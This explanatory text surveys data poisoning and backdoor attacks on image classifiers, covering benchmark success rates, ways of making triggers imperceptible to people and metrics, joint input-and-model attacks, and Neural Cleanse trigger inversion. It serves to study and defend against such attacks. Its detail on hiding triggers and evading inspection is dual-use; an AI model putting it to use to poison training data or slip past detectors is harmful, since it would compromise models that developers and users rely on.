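Schwarzschild and colleagues built a benchmark based on these lessons. It limits every poison perturbation to 8/255, tests every attack on the same randomly chosen targets and lets backdoors use any 5×5 patch at test time. In the "reused network" tests, the victim retrains only the last layer of a pretrained network. The attacker knows this network in some tests but not in others. The poisoning rate is 1% on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet it is 0.25% when the victim trains from scratch. The benchmark also includes *Witches' Brew* and Bullseye Polytope, a 2020 attack related to convex polytope.

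| Attack | CIFAR-10, reused network (known) | CIFAR-10, reused network (unknown) | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, reused network (known) | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 44% |
| *Witches' Brew* | not tested | not tested | 26% | not tested | 32% |
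| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% | 3% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 3% | 0% |

The appendix gives lower figures for some of the same CIFAR-10 tests, such as 16% instead of 22% for feature collision and 24% instead of 33% for convex polytope. No attack performed best in every setting.

The low scores for backdoors apply only to attackers who cannot change labels and must keep each image's changes within 8/255. The benchmark applies this limit to the patch in Turner and colleagues' training images as well, though their own norm bound did not cover it. Without these restrictions, Yang and colleagues' visible-patch attack worked with 50 altered images.

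Geiping and colleagues ran *Witches' Brew* on the CIFAR-10 benchmark themselves and got an average success rate of about 30% across three networks. Preparing the poisons on six networks of three types instead of a single ResNet-18 raised the average to about 41%. Most of the gain came from VGG11, an older type of network, where success rose from 8% to 35%. The benchmark's scores therefore depend partly on how much computation the attacker uses, which neither the number of altered images nor ε measures.

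In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question the use of averages. They used gradient matching to try to make models classify each of 100 aeroplane images from CIFAR-10 as each of the nine other classes, and repeated every attack on eight models with a poisoning rate of 1%. The average success rate was 78.94%, but few pairs of image and target class had a rate close to that. The attack worked on all eight models for 58.67% of the pairs, and less than 40% of the time for 17.44%.

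An image's behaviour in clean training gives a good indication of how hard it is to attack. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean models for 40 rounds each and recorded how often each test image received the right label:

EPA = (number of correct classifications) / (100 × 40).

Attacks on images with low ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) succeeded 93.83% of the time on average. For images with high EPA, the average fell as low as 47.28% for some target labels. Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should report results for the hardest images. Testing on those images is right for an attacker who needs one particular image misclassified, such as the photograph of a specific bag. The average understates how often an attacker who can choose among many targets would succeed, because that attacker will pick an easy one.

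Xu and colleagues also estimate the smallest poisoning rate that could produce a given mistake, without running an attack. They adjust a clean model's parameters just enough to cause the mistake, then calculate how much poison would make training settle on those parameters. The estimate helps rank images by how hard they are to attack, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because other parameters might cause the same mistake with less poison.

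Dunnett and colleagues benchmarked 16 methods for removing backdoors from trained models, running 122,236 experiments across eight attacks and three poisoning ratios. The results varied widely between settings, and most of the newer methods did little better overall than two early ones.

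## Can people see the poisoned images and triggers?

Attackers usually keep changes small so that people won't notice them, but people can sometimes see changes that stay within a norm bound. Some of the "clean-label" images that Schwarzschild and colleagues examined were visibly distorted even though the attack limited the size of the changes. Some researchers therefore also calculate a similarity score between the clean and altered images, although a good score does not always mean that people will miss the change. A few ask people to pick out the altered images.

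### Similarity scores

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures the change in decibels. Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2025), in *3S-Attack*, define it as

PSNR = 10·log₁₀(MAX² / MSE),

where MAX is the largest possible colour value and MSE is the average squared difference between the two images. A higher score means a smaller change. Since the MSE is the squared ℓ2 norm divided by the number of colour values, PSNR is really the ℓ2 norm adjusted for image size.

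PSNR does not depend on where the change is. Changing every colour value by 8/255 gives a PSNR of about 30 decibels on an image of any size. A 3×3 patch that turns black pixels white gives about 21 decibels on a 32×32 image but more than 37 on a 224×224 one. On the larger image, the patch therefore scores better than the 8/255 change, although a white dot on black is probably easier to see.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure. For two images, or two matching blocks of them, x and y, it is

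SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)],

where μ is the average brightness, σ² the variance, σₓᵧ the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that stabilise the division. Identical images score 1. In the version that Li and colleagues used in 2019, the final score is an average over many blocks, so a strong change in one place barely affects it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models*, put an opaque patch on a 224×224 traffic sign and still got an SSIM of 0.966.

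SSIM can also overstate how visible a change is. A slight warp shifts edges out of alignment, which lowers the score even if the picture looks normal. Li and colleagues used a variant that lines up the two images first, which helps with a change of viewing angle but not with local bending.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) matches human judgement more closely. It passes both images through a pretrained network and measures the distance between the network's internal responses, weighted to match people's opinions about which images look alike. Identical images score 0. The score depends on the network, and no particular score marks the point at which a difference becomes visible. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) treats scores above 0.5 as generally perceptible, so it calls its own triggers, which score below 0.29, stealthy. The opaque patch on the traffic sign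 scored 0.137, so it would also be imperceptible by that standard.

The scores can also rank attacks in opposite orders. Yin and colleagues compared two attacks on CIFAR-10: WaNet, which warps the image, and BppAttack, which reduces the number of colours. WaNet had the better PSNR (29.95 against 20.06), but BppAttack had the better SSIM (0.923 against 0.773). Yin and colleagues' own attack beat both on each measure. They concluded that its changes were imperceptible, but did not test this with human viewers.

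### Asking people to find the altered images

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, designed a test that several later papers copied. They picked 25 images at random from a set of German traffic signs and made five altered copies of each, one with their own warp and one with each of four older kinds of trigger. For each attack, they mixed the 25 copies with the 25 originals and asked 40 people whether each image was genuine. The participants had first learned how the attack worked and what its traces looked like. The "fooling rate" is the share of wrong answers.

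For the warp, participants misjudged 28.0% of the images overall, accepting 38.6% of the warped images as genuine and rejecting 17.4% of the genuine ones. The warped images they caught most often included a round sign that was not quite round and a sign with a slightly curved edge.

Nguyen and Tran describe 38.6%, the share of warped images that people accepted as genuine, as not far from the 50% expected from guessing, but this comparison makes the attack look harder to spot than it was. People rejected 17.4% of the genuine images, and someone who rejected images at random at that rate would have accepted 82.6% of the warped ones. The overall error rate is a fairer measure because half of the images were genuine, so a guesser would be wrong 50% of the time no matter how often they answered "fake". People were wrong only 28.0% of the time, so they could often see the difference.

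*BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) repeated the test on traffic signs with its own trigger, which rounds each colour value from the usual 256 levels to the nearest of 32. Dithering then spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels, which hides unnatural bands of colour. Rounding alone changes a value by at most about 4 on the 0 to 255 scale.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the third test, reported in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, on 224×224-pixel photographs of dogs. They showed 40 people 10 altered and 10 unaltered images for each attack. The table gives the overall fooling rates from all three tests.

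| Trigger | Traffic signs (2021) | Traffic signs (2022) | Dogs (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 7.4% | 5.0% | not tested |
| Blended image | 5.7% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| Faint stripes | 2.6% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Fake reflection | 7.7% | 9.8% | not tested |
| Warp (WaNet) | 28.0% | 30.9% | 35.4% |
| Fewer colours (BppAttack) | not tested | 49.4% | 21.4% |
| Hidden message | not tested | not tested | 34.3% |
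| Inserted dog harness | not tested | not tested | 51.3% |

People almost always recognised the older triggers. BppAttack was almost invisible on traffic signs, but in pictures of dogs it was easier to spot than the warp. This may be because its traces are easier to see in larger pictures, or because the two teams tested different versions of the attack. Yin and colleagues reported a PSNR of 20.06 for BppAttack, which corresponds to a typical change of about 25 steps. Rounding to 32 levels would cause a far smaller change, so the strength of the attack seems to vary between papers.

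### One poisoned image in five

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) reports that people, on average, failed a test of whether they could see the poisoning. The attack targets developers who enlarge a small dataset with AI-generated images. It plants the trigger partway through the generation of an image by changing the generator's internal representation of it, and the remaining steps help smooth away visible traces. A norm bound limits the change to that representation but does not directly limit the change to the finished pixels.

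For each of three datasets, Xiang and colleagues assembled 200 groups of five images, with one poisoned image in each group. They told 20 participants what backdoor triggers typically look like and asked them to find the poisoned image. The participants chose the wrong image 80.78% of the time on CIFAR-10 images, 80.43% on ImageNet images and 79.45% on photographs of cars, close to the 80% expected from random guessing.

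Xiang and colleagues say they followed WaNet's protocol, but their fooling rates are on a different scale. An 80% rate in a choice of five is equivalent to a 50% rate when people judge images as genuine or fake. Their result is therefore about as good for the attacker as BppAttack's 49.4% on traffic signs.

Xiang and colleagues' study also had no visible trigger for comparison. In WaNet's test, the low fooling rates for patches and stripes confirmed that participants were paying attention. If each participant in Xiang and colleagues' study judged every group, they looked at 3,000 images, and anyone who got bored and clicked at random would also have been wrong about 80% of the time. A one-in-five test can expose a noticeable trigger. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), 34 students did a similar task with text and found one trigger 97.1% of the time.

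### Visible but unsuspicious

The last row of the earlier table comes from a different kind of attack. Wang, Chen and colleagues point out that someone who sees a poisoned image normally has no clean copy to compare it with. A trigger can therefore be visible, as long as it looks like part of the scene.

One attack used a language model to suggest objects that would look natural in every class of a dataset, such as a red flower or a harness in photographs of dogs. An image-editing model inserted the object, and a third model checked that it was present and fitted the background. The edits can far exceed any norm bound meant to hide faint noise.

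The harness was visible, so Wang, Chen and colleagues tested whether people could tell that it had been edited in. They showed participants 10 photographs with an inserted harness mixed with 10 photographs of dogs that really wore one. Participants accepted 58.5% of the edited photographs as genuine and rejected 44.0% of the real ones, for an overall fooling rate of 51.3%, about what guessing would produce.

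This 51.3% therefore measures something different from the 49.4% for BppAttack. People looking for alterations could not see the colour trigger, whereas people could see the harness but had no reason to suspect it. The harness result also covers only one object in one kind of scene. Wang, Chen and colleagues concede that a red flower can look unrealistic on a vehicle, and for a dataset of both animals and vehicles they suggest adding a trigger such as a harness only to the animals.

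A visible object is useful to an attacker because it can still trigger the backdoor when photographed. When Wang, Chen and colleagues printed triggered dog pictures and photographed the prints, the red flower still worked 97.62% of the time, while a patch never worked. With 5% of the training images poisoned, a real harness in a new photograph triggered the backdoor 61% of the time on one network and 68% on another. However, ordinary dogs wear harnesses too, and their owners might report the errors. Dao and colleagues raised the same problem with sunglasses.

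### Picture size, viewing time and the original

*IU* (2026) includes enlarged versions of its example images because a trigger can look invisible in a figure merely because the figure is small. An inspector who zooms in may therefore catch a trigger that someone scrolling past thumbnails would miss. But Wang, Zhao and colleagues calculated that an attacker who spreads a pattern over the whole image can make it fainter when the image has more pixels. In their experiments, they used changes of 4 steps on 32×32 images and 3 steps on 224×224 images, although the theoretical minimum fell much further, from 2.94 to 0.12.

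The accounts of the WaNet test, the dog test and the one-in-five test don't give viewing times. Participants who knew about the attack and had time to study each picture were probably more alert to changes than someone checking a dataset for blurred photographs. They could still miss changes that a company suspecting an attack would find, because volunteers have less reason to persevere.

WaNet's test also gave participants an unusual clue, because each warped sign and its original were in the same set of 50. Someone who remembered one could compare it with the other. In Xiang and colleagues' test, participants had to compare the poisoned image with four other images, all clean.

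PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all require the original image, so they are poor substitutes for an inspector who doesn't have it. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, adds BRISQUE, which scores the quality of a single image without a reference. But a low-quality photograph hasn't necessarily been altered, and a well-made harness need not lower the quality. A developer who has the originals, for instance because the attacker altered a public dataset, doesn't need to judge by eye, because comparing the files would reveal even a change of one step in one pixel.

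### Wrong labels and large datasets

Participants in all four image tests judged only the pictures. In a real training set each picture also has a label, and a wrong label can reveal the attack even when nobody can see the trigger. Xiang and colleagues give this as a reason for preferring clean-label attacks. Wang, Chen and colleagues labelled every photograph with an inserted harness "Maltese dog", whatever breed it showed, so people who missed the edit might still have noticed a large dog labelled as a small one.

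A wrong label is harder to notice when the classes look similar. The car dataset in Xiang and colleagues' study has 196 classes, and many people would not notice a car labelled as the wrong model. Datasets also contain ordinary labelling mistakes, so even an inspector who notices a wrong label may correct or delete it without suspecting an attack.

Inspection gets harder when poisoned images are rare. In WaNet's test, half the images were altered. Suppose someone checked a dataset of 50,000 images, 1% of them warped, and made mistakes at the same rates as WaNet's participants. They would flag about 307 of the 500 warped images and about 8,600 clean ones, so only about one in 29 flagged images would be poisoned. In practice, someone who found so few poisoned images would probably flag images more cautiously or pay less attention.

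Nobody could look at every image in the largest datasets. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) includes an attack on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet. At one second per pair, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 56 years to inspect them all. An attacker who adds poisoned images to a dataset that large has less need to hide the changes from people, unless automatic filters flag suspicious images for human review.

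In WaNet, as in Doan and colleagues' paper, the attacker delivers a finished model, so a customer could notice the trigger only by looking at the inputs at test time.

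## How do these limits compare with those for adversarial examples?

Poisoning researchers took their norm bounds from work on adversarial examples, in which the attacker alters a test input rather than the training data. The standard limit there is the ℓp ball, which contains all inputs within a distance ε of a given input. Critics say this limit doesn't match human perception or what real attackers do. Much of this criticism also applies to poisoning, but the two kinds of attack differ enough that a sensible bound for one can be poor for the other.

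### Why researchers chose norm bounds

If someone repaints the cat in a picture as a dog, a model that labels the picture "dog" is correct. Researchers therefore needed a way to keep the true label the same without asking people about every altered image, and the simplest was to allow only small changes. According to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the first work in the field measured changes with the ℓ2 norm. Later papers mostly used ℓ∞.

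Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, explains this preference with pairs of MNIST digits. One pair, a 7 and a 9, looked alike and were only 19.9 apart in ℓ1 distance and 3.21 in ℓ2 distance. Moving all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.3 towards grey leaves the digit readable, but the change measures about 235 in ℓ1 and 8.4 in ℓ2. By both measures, a 7 faded this way is farther from the original 7 than the 9 is. The ℓ∞ norm ranks the two correctly, at 0.3 for the faded 7 and 0.996 for the 9. Goodfellow concedes that ℓ0 and ℓ1 can do better in other cases.

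Norm bounds also make attacks easy to compute. Let gᵢ be the rate at which the model's loss grows as colour value i increases. A small change δ then raises the loss by about Σgᵢδᵢ. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, the most damaging choice is δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ), which moves every value by the full amount in whichever direction hurts more. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, repeat this in smaller steps of size α:

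x_new = clip(x_old + α·sign(g)).

If a colour value differs from the original by more than ε, the clip operation sets it to the nearest permitted value. Projected gradient descent, the method that uses this step, became a standard attack. Knowing the range of each value also helps with proofs, because a computer can track the ranges through the network's layers and check whether any permitted input could change the prediction.

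Mądry and colleagues used ℓ∞ bounds of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and later papers often kept both. Even after adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples as training data, their CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 45.8% under attack. The MNIST model's accuracy fell only from 98.8% to 89.3%, although its bound was almost ten times as large. MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, so rounding each one to the nearer extreme undoes most changes smaller than 0.5. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker with a bound above 0.5 could turn any image uniformly grey.

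Mądry and colleagues chose the ball as an approximation of visual similarity and left better measures to future research. Neither 0.3 nor 8/255 came from an experiment on human vision.

### Does a small norm keep the picture the same?

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, concluded that a small norm of the difference between two images is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to look alike. Participants in their experiments often saw a different object or digit in an image changed within the usual bounds. As with warped triggers, a barely visible shift can also have a large norm. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made the same point about shifts in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*.

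Switching to another standard measure may not help. Sen, Zhu and colleagues found in a behavioural study that structural similarity and distances based on neural networks also failed to match human perception.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that the mismatch can make a "robust" model worse. They turned an MNIST 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. A model trained to ignore changes of that size still classifies the image as a 3, which is now wrong. They call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example because the attacker exploits the model's failure to change its output.

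Tramèr and colleagues then attacked a model that was proven to keep its correct prediction on 87% of the MNIST test images under any change of up to 0.4 in ℓ∞. But a change of that size can fade white ink to 0.6 and brighten the black background to 0.4, so a stroke can nearly vanish. They altered 100 images within this bound and asked several people to label each one.

| Limit (ℓ∞) | How they made the changes | Images that people relabelled as another digit |
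|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | By algorithm | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | By algorithm | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

With changes of up to 0.4, the model with the guarantee agreed with people on 60% of the images made by the algorithm and 12% of those made by hand. Where they disagreed, the model's prediction stayed the same, as guaranteed, but was wrong. Even changes within the usual MNIST bound of 0.3 sometimes changed the correct label.

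The same problem would affect guarantees against triggers. A 5×5 patch covers 25 pixels, more than the 20 that turned the 3 into a 5. A model guaranteed to keep labelling that image a 3 after any change of up to 25 pixels would therefore mislabel the 5.

A perfect distance measure would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding one is as hard as the classification task itself. Under such a measure, every image would be closer to all images with its own label than to any image with a different label. A program could then classify a new image correctly by comparing it with one labelled example of each class and choosing the label of the nearest one.

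Changes limited to 8/255 are less likely to alter the true label of a colour photograph, because they are much fainter. The ℓ2 norm is a less reliable guide to whether a photograph's true label has changed. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 size of 19. Moving every colour value in a 224×224 image by 12 or 13 steps out of 255 has about the same ℓ2 size, but the image still shows the goldfinch.

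### Would an attacker stay inside the ball?

Gilmer and colleagues had a more basic objection to the "standard rules" they found in more than fifty papers, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input, changes it by at most ε and wins if the model errs. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to keep the change indistinguishable, and found no convincing example. Many papers mentioned an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash, but that attacker could knock the sign over instead.

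They proposed five sets of rules for what the attacker may submit:

- Indistinguishable perturbation: a given input, changed in ways that nobody can detect.
- Content-preserving perturbation: a given input, changed in any way that keeps its content. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the picture visibly, because viewers don't mind.
- Non-suspicious input: anything that looks real to a person.
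- Content-constrained input: anything that carries a certain payload, such as a working piece of malware or an advertisement in a spam email.
- Unconstrained input: anything at all, for example to unlock a stolen phone.

Outside image recognition, there may be no human viewer whose perception the norm approximates. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) describes norms in such settings as a somewhat arbitrary limit on the attacker's abilities. For network traffic data, it instead keeps each altered feature, such as the packet rate, within the range already seen for the relevant class.

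### The case for a well-defined test

Researchers can defend the ball without claiming that it describes real attackers. An attacker with more freedom can do everything that a bounded attacker can, so a model that fails inside the ball also fails against freer attackers. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe resistance to bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and as useful because researchers can compare methods on it. Tramèr and colleagues' results limit this argument to balls that preserve the true label, because a robust model should change its answer when an MNIST image has become a different digit.

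The ball is also worth studying for reasons unrelated to security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that tiny changes to inputs can reduce a model with superhuman accuracy to random guessing, which suggests that the model makes decisions very differently from people. Robustness is therefore a measure of a kind of progress that accuracy does not measure. Gilmer and colleagues accept such reasons and object only to papers that claim to make real systems safer.

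Rando and colleagues (2026) argue that research on language models no longer has even this simple test. Bounds made sense for images because the right answer depended on the original input, so an altered picture of a cat still had to show a cat. Developers want a chatbot never to produce certain harmful text, whatever the prompt, so there is no original input to stay close to. The paper lists seven obstacles to progress across six research areas. Only poisoning (including backdoors) faces all seven, among them unclear definitions of success, unbounded attacks and training sets with no clear boundaries.

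Rando and colleagues recommend that scientific work study formally defined sub-problems, but they accept loosely defined demonstrations where the harm is clear and immediate. They also present the opposing view that researchers have dropped artificial limits because they are finally working on real security problems. Work on image poisoning already has candidates for such sub-problems, since Sosnin and colleagues (2026) and Rose and Oprea (2026) both specify exactly how many examples the attacker may alter and by how much.

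### Point by point

The table compares an adversarial example with the two changes that a backdoor attacker makes.

| | Adversarial example | Poisoned training image | Trigger at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the attacker makes the change | After training | Before or during training | After training, usually with a pattern chosen earlier |
| Who could inspect it | Anyone who sees the model's inputs | Collectors, labellers and auditors of the data | Anyone who sees the model's inputs |
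| Inputs it must work on | Usually one | One target or many, together with the other poisons | Many, including unseen ones |
| Whether the attacker has altered the model | No | Not yet | Yes |
| What a bound should preserve | The true label | A plausible image and, in clean-label attacks, a correct label | An input that arouses no suspicion, if anyone is watching |

Someone making an adversarial example can tailor it to the finished model, but a poisoner who controls only data must choose the altered images before the victim picks a network and training settings. This is one reason many poisons fail on an unfamiliar network. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender who acts after the attacker has a significant advantage, because they can collect samples of the attack and train on them. A poisoning victim gets this advantage only after learning which samples are poisoned.

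An attacker faces a harder problem with a trigger than with an ordinary adversarial perturbation, because the same pattern usually has to work on many images. The attacker compensates by changing the model. Gu and colleagues' single-pixel mark worked on almost every digit because the model had learned during training to react to it.

The last row of the table matters most when choosing a bound. In a dirty-label attack, the label is already wrong, so keeping the image close to the original does not correct it. A clean-label poison must match its label and look ordinary, but an inspector who has never seen the original cannot tell how much the image was changed. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, the poison is a non-suspicious input with a correct label. Cloaks on personal photographs are content-preserving perturbations, because the owner still wants to use the picture.

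### Borrowing 8/255

Schwarzschild and colleagues took the bound of 8/255 from common practice in research on adversarial examples so that they could compare attacks fairly under the same limit. They acknowledged that avoiding automated detection may often matter more to an attacker than keeping images visually similar.

The 8/255 limit, borrowed from work on adversarial examples, works reasonably well for comparing poisoning attacks on equal terms, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. Papers on adversarial examples mostly use the limit to test defences, and a model that fails at 8/255 has a real weakness. The poisoning benchmark instead uses it to test attacks, and an attack that fails at 8/255 may succeed once the attacker ignores the limit. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe. For example, the attack by Yang, Miller and Kesidis breaks the benchmark's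 rules by using visible patches and wrong labels, and it needs only 50 altered images.

For an adversarial example, the norm and ε specify everything the attacker may do to the input. In poisoning, the attacker's strength also depends on how many images they can alter, whether they can change labels and what they can do at test time.

Finally, the worst attack that a bound permits is harder to find for poisoning than for adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search for adversarial examples 100,000 times on individual test images and kept reaching similar losses, which suggests that the search came close to the worst case for their models. A poisoner would have to retrain the victim's model to check each candidate exactly, so researchers rely on approximations, and an attack that uses a better approximation might succeed where a published one failed. Testing is error-prone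 even for adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later work found to be weaker than reported.

Gilmer and colleagues recommend checking whether an attack does better under stricter rules, and this check is just as useful for poisoning. They call such a result "hardness inversion". It means something is wrong with the comparison, because the less restricted attacker could have used the same changes. The comparisons of clean-label backdoors by Souri and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues both show this pattern, although differences in scoring and setup explain part of it.

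### Changing the input and the model together

An attacker who can alter both the model and the test input can make a smaller change to each. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, studied this trade-off for an attacker who supplies the victim's model. The attacker starts with an input x₀ and a clean model with parameters θ₀, and looks for altered versions x and θ that minimise

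L(x, t; θ), subject to ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε and D(θ, θ₀) ≤ d.

Here t is the attacker's target label, and D is the average difference between the two models' predictions on other inputs. The bound d therefore limits side effects rather than the size of the parameter change. The attack is an ordinary adversarial example if d = 0, and poisoning without a trigger if ε = 0. In a backdoor attack, a single change to the input must make the model assign the same label to many inputs.

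Pang and colleagues alternated between adjusting the input with projected gradient descent and retraining the model on ordinary data mixed with copies of the altered input. They attacked 1,000 test images from each of four datasets and required the model to assign the wrong label with 90% confidence. They compared the results with those of attacks that changed only the input or only the model.

On traffic signs, combining poisoning with 5% of the input change that an adversarial example would need caused over 48% less side effect than poisoning alone. On CIFAR-10, accepting 10% of the side effects of poisoning alone reduced the necessary input change by 37%. The reduction on traffic signs is small in absolute terms, because poisoning alone lowered accuracy on other signs by only 0.27 percentage points.

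Together, the two changes also have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. On photographs of skin lesions, average confidence in the wrong label was about 25% with 20% of the full input change, about 40% with 20% of the side effects allowed, and more than 80% with both.

Pang and colleagues explain this geometrically. To get an unaltered input misclassified, the attacker has to push the boundary between two classes outwards until it passes the input. Everything else inside the resulting bulge changes its label too. They model the bulge as a cap cut from a sphere in as many dimensions, n, as the input has values. Moving the input a fraction z of the way to the boundary reduces the height of the cap by that fraction. If the cap is shallow, its volume shrinks by a factor of roughly

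(1 − z)^((n + 1)/2).

With n = 50, moving the input 10% of the way removes about 93% of the volume. The measured savings were much smaller than the formula predicts for images with thousands of values, so the sphere explains why the trade-off exists but not its size.

A tight limit on changes to the input can therefore lead an attacker to change the model more, which leaves other signs of the attack. On ImageNet, Pang and colleagues raised the input change from zero to 35% of its full size. The share of attacks that one detector of unusual inputs caught rose from 17% to 53%, while the share that a detector of unusual model behaviour caught fell from 63% to 44%.

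They also retrained the poisoned skin-lesion model on adversarial examples. Ordinary attacks with changes of up to 0.03, close to 8/255, then succeeded less than 40% of the time. The joint attack still succeeded almost 80% of the time with changes of at most 0.001. That is a quarter of one colour step, so saving the altered picture as an ordinary image file would round the change away. The attacker would need to feed the unrounded pixel values directly to the model.

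The joint method makes larger triggers more effective too. Pang and colleagues compared it with TrojanNN, an earlier attack that designs the trigger first and then retrains the model. On traffic signs, with a trigger 40% as wide as the image and 70% transparent, the joint method's success rate was 39 percentage points higher. Two attackers under the same trigger limit can therefore have very different success rates, depending on how much control they have over training.

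### Trigger-like weaknesses in untampered models

Most adversarial perturbations are designed for one image. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single change v, with ‖v‖ ≤ ε, that alters the model's prediction for a large share of inputs. Pang and colleagues describe a backdoor trigger as a perturbation of this kind. However, an attacker finds a universal perturbation in a model that is already trained, whereas a backdoor attacker makes the model vulnerable to the trigger during training.

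A natural backdoor is a pattern that causes a model nobody has tampered with to assign many inputs to one particular label. It can arise when a feature is strongly linked to a class in unpoisoned training data. For example, if nearly every training photograph of a ship contains water, the model may label a lorry as a ship when a patch of water is pasted onto it. The sunglasses used by Dao and colleagues had a similar effect for one pair of people, even before any poisoning.

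Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) point out in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* that if a poisoned model misclassifies B(x), a triggered version of image x, then B(x) is also an adversarial example of that model, with a perturbation size of ‖B(x) − x‖ₚ. (The term "adversarial example" is used here in a wider sense that includes poisoned models.) They asked whether an outsider who had the model, but neither the trigger nor the training data, could find a working trigger.

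Their method first makes the model less sensitive to faint noise. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, cleans each copy with a denoising network and takes the most common prediction. Adversarial examples for this smoothed model need much larger changes (the experiments used ℓ2 bounds of 20 or 60), but a person can interpret those changes more easily. For classifiers with a patch backdoor, the changes often contained distinct spots in the trigger's colours. A person then cut out such a spot, or made a plain patch in its colour, and pasted it onto other images.

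Some of these improvised patches worked as well as the original trigger or better. People other than the attacker who planted a backdoor can therefore exploit it. The method requires human judgement and a patch trigger, so it doesn't directly apply to warps or blended images. The colours of the spots were also less informative when the trigger was random noise.

Adversarial patches can fool ordinary models too, so Sun and colleagues tested whether that was all they had found. They ran the same procedure on clean classifiers, and it did not break them. In these tests, poisoning had made the models much easier to control with a patch. The result doesn't rule out natural backdoors in clean classifiers, because a direct search for the most effective patch might still find one that this procedure misses.

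A trigger's success rate on a poisoned model is therefore hard to interpret without the same trigger's rate on a clean model. If a patch sends 95% of images to the target label after poisoning and 30% before, the poisoning accounts for 65 percentage points. Natural backdoors also complicate trigger inversion, since finding a small pattern that controls a model's output doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

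## Does limiting a trigger's size make it harder to detect?

A person may miss a small or faint trigger, but software can look for other signs. One well-known family of detectors searches for small triggers, so limiting a trigger's size can make the backdoor easier to detect. Other detectors examine the training data, the model's internal features or its weights, and the size of the change to the image is a poor guide to how easily they can find a backdoor.

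### Searching a model for a small trigger

Trigger inversion means searching for a small input change that makes a trained model give many inputs the same label. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) gave the method the form that many later detectors follow. In its threat model, the defender has the trained model and some clean, correctly labelled images, but has never seen the trigger.

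In an untampered model, a pattern that turns every photograph into a "stop sign" has to override whatever the photographs contain, so it normally has to be large. A backdoored model has a shortcut, because the attacker's trigger already sends everything to the target label. The smallest pattern that does so can't be larger than that trigger. If the trigger is small, the target label should therefore need a much smaller pattern than the other labels. The search has four steps:

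1. Describe a candidate trigger with a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives each pixel an opacity between 0 and 1. Adding the trigger to an image x produces x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.
2. Pick a label t and look for the mask and pattern that minimise L(f(x′), t) + λ·‖m‖₁ over the clean images. The first term falls as the model f moves the altered images towards label t, and the second penalises large masks. The program keeps adjusting the weight λ so that more than 99% of the images still end up with label t.
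3. Repeat the search for every label, which gives one mask size per label.
4. Check whether any size is abnormally small. Let M be the median size and MAD the median distance of the sizes from M. A label counts as infected if (M − ‖m‖₁) / (1.4826 × MAD) is greater than 2.

Suppose the ten labels of a model need masks of size 12, 62, 68, 72, 76, 80, 84, 88, 94 and 98. The median is 78 and the MAD is 10, so the first label scores 66/14.8, or about 4.5, and the test flags it. If the attacker had used a larger trigger and the first label needed a mask of size 55, its score would be about 1.6 and the model would pass.

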